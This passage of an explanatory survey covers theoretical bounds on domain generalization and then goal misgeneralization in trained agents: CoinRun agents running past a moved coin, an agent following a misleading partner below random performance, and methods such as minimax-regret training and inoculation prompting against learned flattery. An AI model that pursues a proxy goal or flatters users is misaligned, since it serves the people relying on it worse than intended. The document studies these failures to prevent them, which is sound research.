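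They therefore add restrictions that make the problem easier. If the domains differ by at most $\sigma$ on a suitable measure of distance, the shift adds at most $\sigma$ to the bound on ERM's excess error. If the same examples can occur in every domain, and none is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another, the $1/\sqrt n$ term disappears and the shift adds at most $\rho-1$ times the training error. With $\rho = 3$ and a training error of 2%, the shift adds at most 4 percentage points, and plenty of data from a single domain may be enough. A new drawing style does not meet this condition, because a sketch cannot occur in a collection of photographs. Under both restrictions, they again find little room for other algorithms to improve on ERM.

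The guarantee also depends on the assumption that all domains come from one population. If nearly all domains in that population resembled the two ordinary sources of Colored MNIST, a model could have low average error and still fail completely on a rare domain where the correlation between color and label is reversed. The guarantee is therefore much more informative about typical new hospitals than about an unusual one.

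### How many source domains are needed?

Gouk and colleagues' lower bound uses problems where each input has the same label probabilities in every domain. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang study problems where an input's label can vary between domains. They allow unlimited data from each source domain, so only the number of domains is limited.

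Suppose 55% of hospitals call a borderline pattern a tumour and the rest call it healthy. Unlimited slides from one hospital show only that hospital's practice. If three hospitals are chosen at random, most of them will call the pattern healthy about 43% of the time, and with nine hospitals this still happens about 38% of the time. A learner therefore needs data from many hospitals to identify the more common label reliably, and it has to do this for many patterns at once.

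For $v$ possible inputs and $n$ source domains, the theorem gives a lower bound on the excess error of the best algorithm in the worst case:

$$\text{excess error} \ge c\,\min\!\left(\frac{v-1}{n\beta},\; \sqrt{\frac{v-1}{n}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how one-sided the disagreement is, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. Halving the bound takes four times as many domains when the split is nearly even, because the square root applies, and twice as many when the majority is clearer.

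Wang and colleagues blame the weak results in DomainBed on its small number of training domains. However, the theorem requires at least as many source domains as the VC dimension of the class, and a neural network trained on three domains falls far short of this. The researchers conjecture that the error could be even higher with fewer domains.

They also trained nine DomainBed algorithms on up to 192 versions of Colored MNIST, each with a randomly chosen level of agreement between colour and label. In the test domain, colour was unrelated to the label. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the algorithms under training-domain validation.

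| Source domains | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | MLDG | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 67.1 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| 12 | 72.8 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.4 |

More domains helped every method, and ERM came close to the 75% accuracy possible from shape alone. Agreement between colour and label was drawn evenly from the whole range, so colour matches the label about half the time in the pooled data, and using it does little to reduce ERM's training error. Each new domain also added training images, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more domains from that of more data. The result fits the earlier evidence that varied training data matters more than the choice of algorithm.

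The extra domains did not give the specialized methods a useful lead over ERM. With 192 domains, MLDG was 0.2 points ahead and IRM was 1.5 points behind. All methods used default settings, so tuning might have helped IRM. In the WILDS molecule dataset, which has 120,084 domains by Wang and colleagues' count, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all did worse than ERM. A shortage of domains, which can explain low accuracy on new domains, therefore does not by itself explain why the specialized methods fail to beat ERM.

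### Low average error or low error everywhere

ERM minimizes an average, which can hide a serious failure. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, illustrate this with two rules, one equally good everywhere and one that varies between domains:

| Rule | Error on half the domains | Error on the other half | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
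| Even | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Uneven | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

With enough source domains of equal size, ERM picks the uneven rule because its average error is 5 points lower. If the two labels are equally common, that rule does no better than random guessing on half the domains. Someone who must guarantee an error of at most 35% at every hospital needs the even rule.

Dwork and colleagues therefore analyse a min-max version of ERM, which picks the rule with the lowest error on the worst source domain. Its objective is much the same as Group DRO's. With enough source domains, the min-max version picks the even rule. But if only three are drawn at random, there is a 12.5% chance that they all fall in the uneven rule's good half, and then it picks the uneven rule too. With ten source domains, the chance is 0.1%.

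They introduce the domain shattering dimension to work out how many domains are enough in general. Its definition uses an acceptable error $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$. A class of rules shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some rule has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in one part and above $\tau$ on every domain in the other. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

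For example, let $\tau$ be 30% and $\alpha$ 10 points. Shattering two hospitals takes four rules: one with an error below 20% at both, one with an error above 30% at both, and, for each hospital, one with an error below 20% there and above 30% at the other. If a class can shatter many hospitals, a rule's success at some of them is little evidence of how it will do at the rest. If the hospitals are so similar that no rule can succeed at one and fail at another, the dimension is at most 1.

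The main theorem assumes that some rule in the class has an error comfortably below $\tau$ in every domain. If the dimension is $d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of new domains on which the min-max rule's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a dimension of 5 and a failure rate of 5%, this suggests about 100 source domains, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is far more than DomainBed has. The researchers also prove a lower bound for all algorithms that matches this up to the $\log^2 n$ factor, although it applies to a slightly larger family of domains and uses a slightly stricter error limit.

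The dimension is at most of order $V\log(1/\alpha)$, where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class. Any class that can be learned from finitely many examples in the ordinary setting can therefore also be learned from finitely many domains, if some rule works in all of them. Learning can require far fewer domains than ordinary learning requires examples. The theorem places no other conditions on how the domains are related, but developers with data from a few hospitals cannot easily check whether any rule meets the error limit at every hospital.

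Group DRO's average in DomainBed may be low because the method gives up some average accuracy to protect the worst domain, as the even rule does. DomainBed's averages cannot show whether that trade was worthwhile, and the benchmark has only about three source domains, too few for the guarantee to mean much.

### Which results apply to every algorithm?

The lower bounds in the table cover every algorithm, but they describe the hardest problems in a class. On an easier problem, a method whose assumptions hold can beat ERM. The theory therefore gives a reason to doubt that one method will win everywhere, but it does not predict the near-ties in DomainBed.

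| Result | Algorithms covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Two worlds with the same training data | All | Nothing rules out either world |
| Bound on target error | Any that pick a rule from the class | Useful only if the divergence and λ are small |
| Impossibility theorems | All that lack target labels | Small divergence or a good joint rule is missing |
| Upper bound of Gouk and colleagues | ERM | Domains drawn from one population, average error |
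| Lower bound of Gouk and colleagues | All | The same, for the hardest problem under covariate shift |
| Lower bound of Wang and colleagues | All | Labels vary between domains, at least as many domains as the VC dimension |
| Upper bound of Dwork and colleagues | Min-max ERM | Some rule has low error in every domain |
| Lower bound of Dwork and colleagues | All | Hardest case in a slightly larger family of domains |
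| Limits of invariant risk minimization | IRM and closely related methods | Mostly linear models with too few source domains |

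## What does the record imply for fixing goal misgeneralization?

When more than one rule fits the training data, the data don't determine how a model will behave in a new domain. The same problem arises for agents, which learn to act by trial and reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. It can happen even if the reward was always correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals by behaviour, so the term does not imply that an agent has desires.

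An agent that pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that stops working. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When it was given a new partner that visited them in a wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far below a random agent, although it could observe its own negative rewards. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it only got stuck.

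### The coin experiment

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

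Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of them greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and moving it in more helped further. The 100,000 different layouts had not been enough, because the coin was at the end of the level in all of them.

### From benchmarks to goals

The results on domain generalization suggest an argument about how to prevent this failure:

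1. Several goals fit the training data about equally well.
2. Which one an agent pursues in a new setting is therefore a problem of generalizing to new distributions.
3. Changes to the training objective have rarely solved such problems.
4. Varied data, pretraining or information about the new setting must therefore do much of the work.

Shah and colleagues give an example of different goals fitting the same data. An assistant learns from Alice's past choices how to book flights for her. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. In both training examples, Alice picks the only non-stop flight, which happens to be at night. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices equally well, but an assistant that learned them would book the most expensive flight when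 choosing among non-stop flights at the same time of day. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training data contain some evidence against it. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns rewards for apples and can collect shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them during training. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Shields had never earned a reward in training, but this was too little evidence to change the behaviour.

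The choice between goals that fit the training data is also partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, or two different objects one after the other. They gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. In 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the order of training could change the final ones.

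Brown and Young can also predict an agent's preferences from its training history with a small model. The order of training tasks is therefore a possible tool for developers, and one that DomainBed did not test. The evidence so far comes from simple mazes, and even there the results may depend on details. Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes, but in a maze used by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

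### How relevant are the benchmarks to goals?

Benchmarks such as DomainBed measure accuracy, and a model can become more accurate without learning a better goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings and a faulty estimate of reward. A better model of its surroundings would make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. Larger networks improved accuracy in DomainBed, but this alone is no reason to expect them to learn the intended goal.

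Shah and colleagues count some errors in image classification as goal misgeneralization, such as detecting rulers instead of skin cancer. But many benchmark datasets, such as PACS, have no known competing rule that fits the training data as well as the intended one, and some cannot test for spurious features. The most relevant evidence therefore comes from a few datasets, including Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. On these, some methods beat standard training by a wide margin when they had group labels or when researchers used target data to choose the settings.

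Colored MNIST may also make the problem look harder than it is for agents with a correct reward, because its flipped labels make colour a better cue than digit shape in training. In CoinRun, an agent that seeks the coin can earn the reward in every level, while one that runs right misses some coins once their position varies. Ordinary training then favours the intended goal, which may be why so few altered levels were enough.

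However, changing the objective can do little if the coin never moves during training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that methods for learning invariant predictors, such as IRM, might help, but they did not test this. If running right earns the full reward in every training domain, an invariance penalty won't discourage that behavior.

A comparison within reinforcement learning agrees with DomainBed, although it did not test which goals the agents learned. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) changed the physics of six simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. It compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two schemes designed for generalization, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt, which resembles Group DRO, trains on the episodes with the lowest reward. RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can adapt to each environment.

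Overall, the ordinary algorithms generalized better than EPOpt and RL². EPOpt helped only when combined with PPO, on tasks with continuous actions and with one of two network designs. RL² was hard to train.

### How much variation is enough?

Unlike hospitals, designers of simulated environments can create new training domains at will. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used three maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from its competitor. The table compares their results for ordinary training with those from CoinRun.

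| Game | Competing goal | Variation with which ordinary training did well |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Run to the right-hand end | Coin moved in 2% of levels |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Run to the right-hand end | Coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level |
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | Cheese elsewhere in about 10% of levels |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish apart in about 1% of levels |
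| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | More keys than chests in about 10% of levels |

The amount of randomization needed differs between games, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The designers of these games also knew which correlation to break. Shah and colleagues see anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation as a core difficulty, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. In their example, an assistant that arranges Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic might learn to book restaurants, when the intended goal was to meet wherever she prefers. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

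### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that does not require designers to know the competing goal. It uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the agent achieves. For a policy $\pi$ (the agent's rule for choosing actions) and a level $\theta$, with $V$ for the expected return, regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

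Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest when an adversary picks the levels:

$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

where $\Lambda$ is the adversary's mix of levels.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may stop with such an agent. It could then lose the full return in a new setting where the cheese is never in the corner. Under minimax regret, the adversary can choose levels so that the cheese is always elsewhere, and the agent then loses up to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.02 of the minimax-regret optimum loses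 at most 0.02 in any new mix of the levels available to the adversary. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not give the same protection. If a wall makes the cheese unreachable, every policy gets a return of zero, and the agent learns nothing from that level. Its regret there is also zero, so a regret-based adversary avoids the level.

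In practice, the adversary estimates regret and replays the levels where it is highest. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of levels separated the goals, while ordinary training failed at that share. The strongest version also makes small changes to the levels and calculates the best possible return exactly. It did well in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

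The method depends heavily on its estimate of regret. A version that estimated the best return from the agent's own past results did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. High returns are hard to reach by chance in that game, so the estimates were misleading.

This is direct evidence that a better algorithm can reduce goal misgeneralization, and it counts against a strong reading of the third step. The algorithm changes which levels the agent sees, but the agent still learns with PPO. Rare levels that separate the goals resemble the rare groups in subpopulation shift, where reweighting often helps. If no training level separates the goals, replay alone cannot supply one, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues could then prevent the failure only by letting the adversary edit levels to create some that do. They also assume that the reward is correct in these unusual levels, which may not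 be true for complex tasks.

### Using information about the new setting

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) cite the DomainBed result as background and test ACE, a method that receives unlabelled images from the new levels. The agent explores 50 levels where the coin has been moved, and receives no reward. ACE compares the images from these levels with the training data and produces two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. The agent can pursue both, or a person can look at an example of each and choose one. The agent then trains in the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

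| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | None | 55.5% |
| Standard training | None | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | Unlabelled images | 65.4% |
| ACE, pursuing the chosen goal | Unlabelled images and one human choice | 71.7% |

The human choice matters because images cannot show which goal the designer intended. One choice between two options is enough here only because the intended goal is one of them. The best agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong. ACE is also proprietary, the company that makes it ran the test, and no other method received the same images.

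Pretraining a language model on large amounts of text does not guarantee that the intended goal will carry over to new inputs. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model from 2021, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values, which it had to ask for before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Newer models may well avoid this mistake.

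*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a way to steer what language models learn from further training. If the training answers are helpful but also flattering, the developer adds an instruction to flatter the user during training and removes it when the model is in use. The unwanted trait then tends to appear less than it would after training without the instruction, possibly because the instruction already produces the flattery, so training changes the model's usual behaviour less.

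The developer has to know the unwanted trait, because only instructions that match it work. Some of the trait can still appear when the instruction is absent, and the experiments cover only training on example answers, not reinforcement learning. The method changes the training prompts but not the objective, which fits the argument that much of the benefit comes from information about the unwanted behaviour.

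Developers can also continue training on data from actual use, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes as a promising way to narrow the gap between training and deployment. But the correction can come too late. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. The agent kept learning throughout, but it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.
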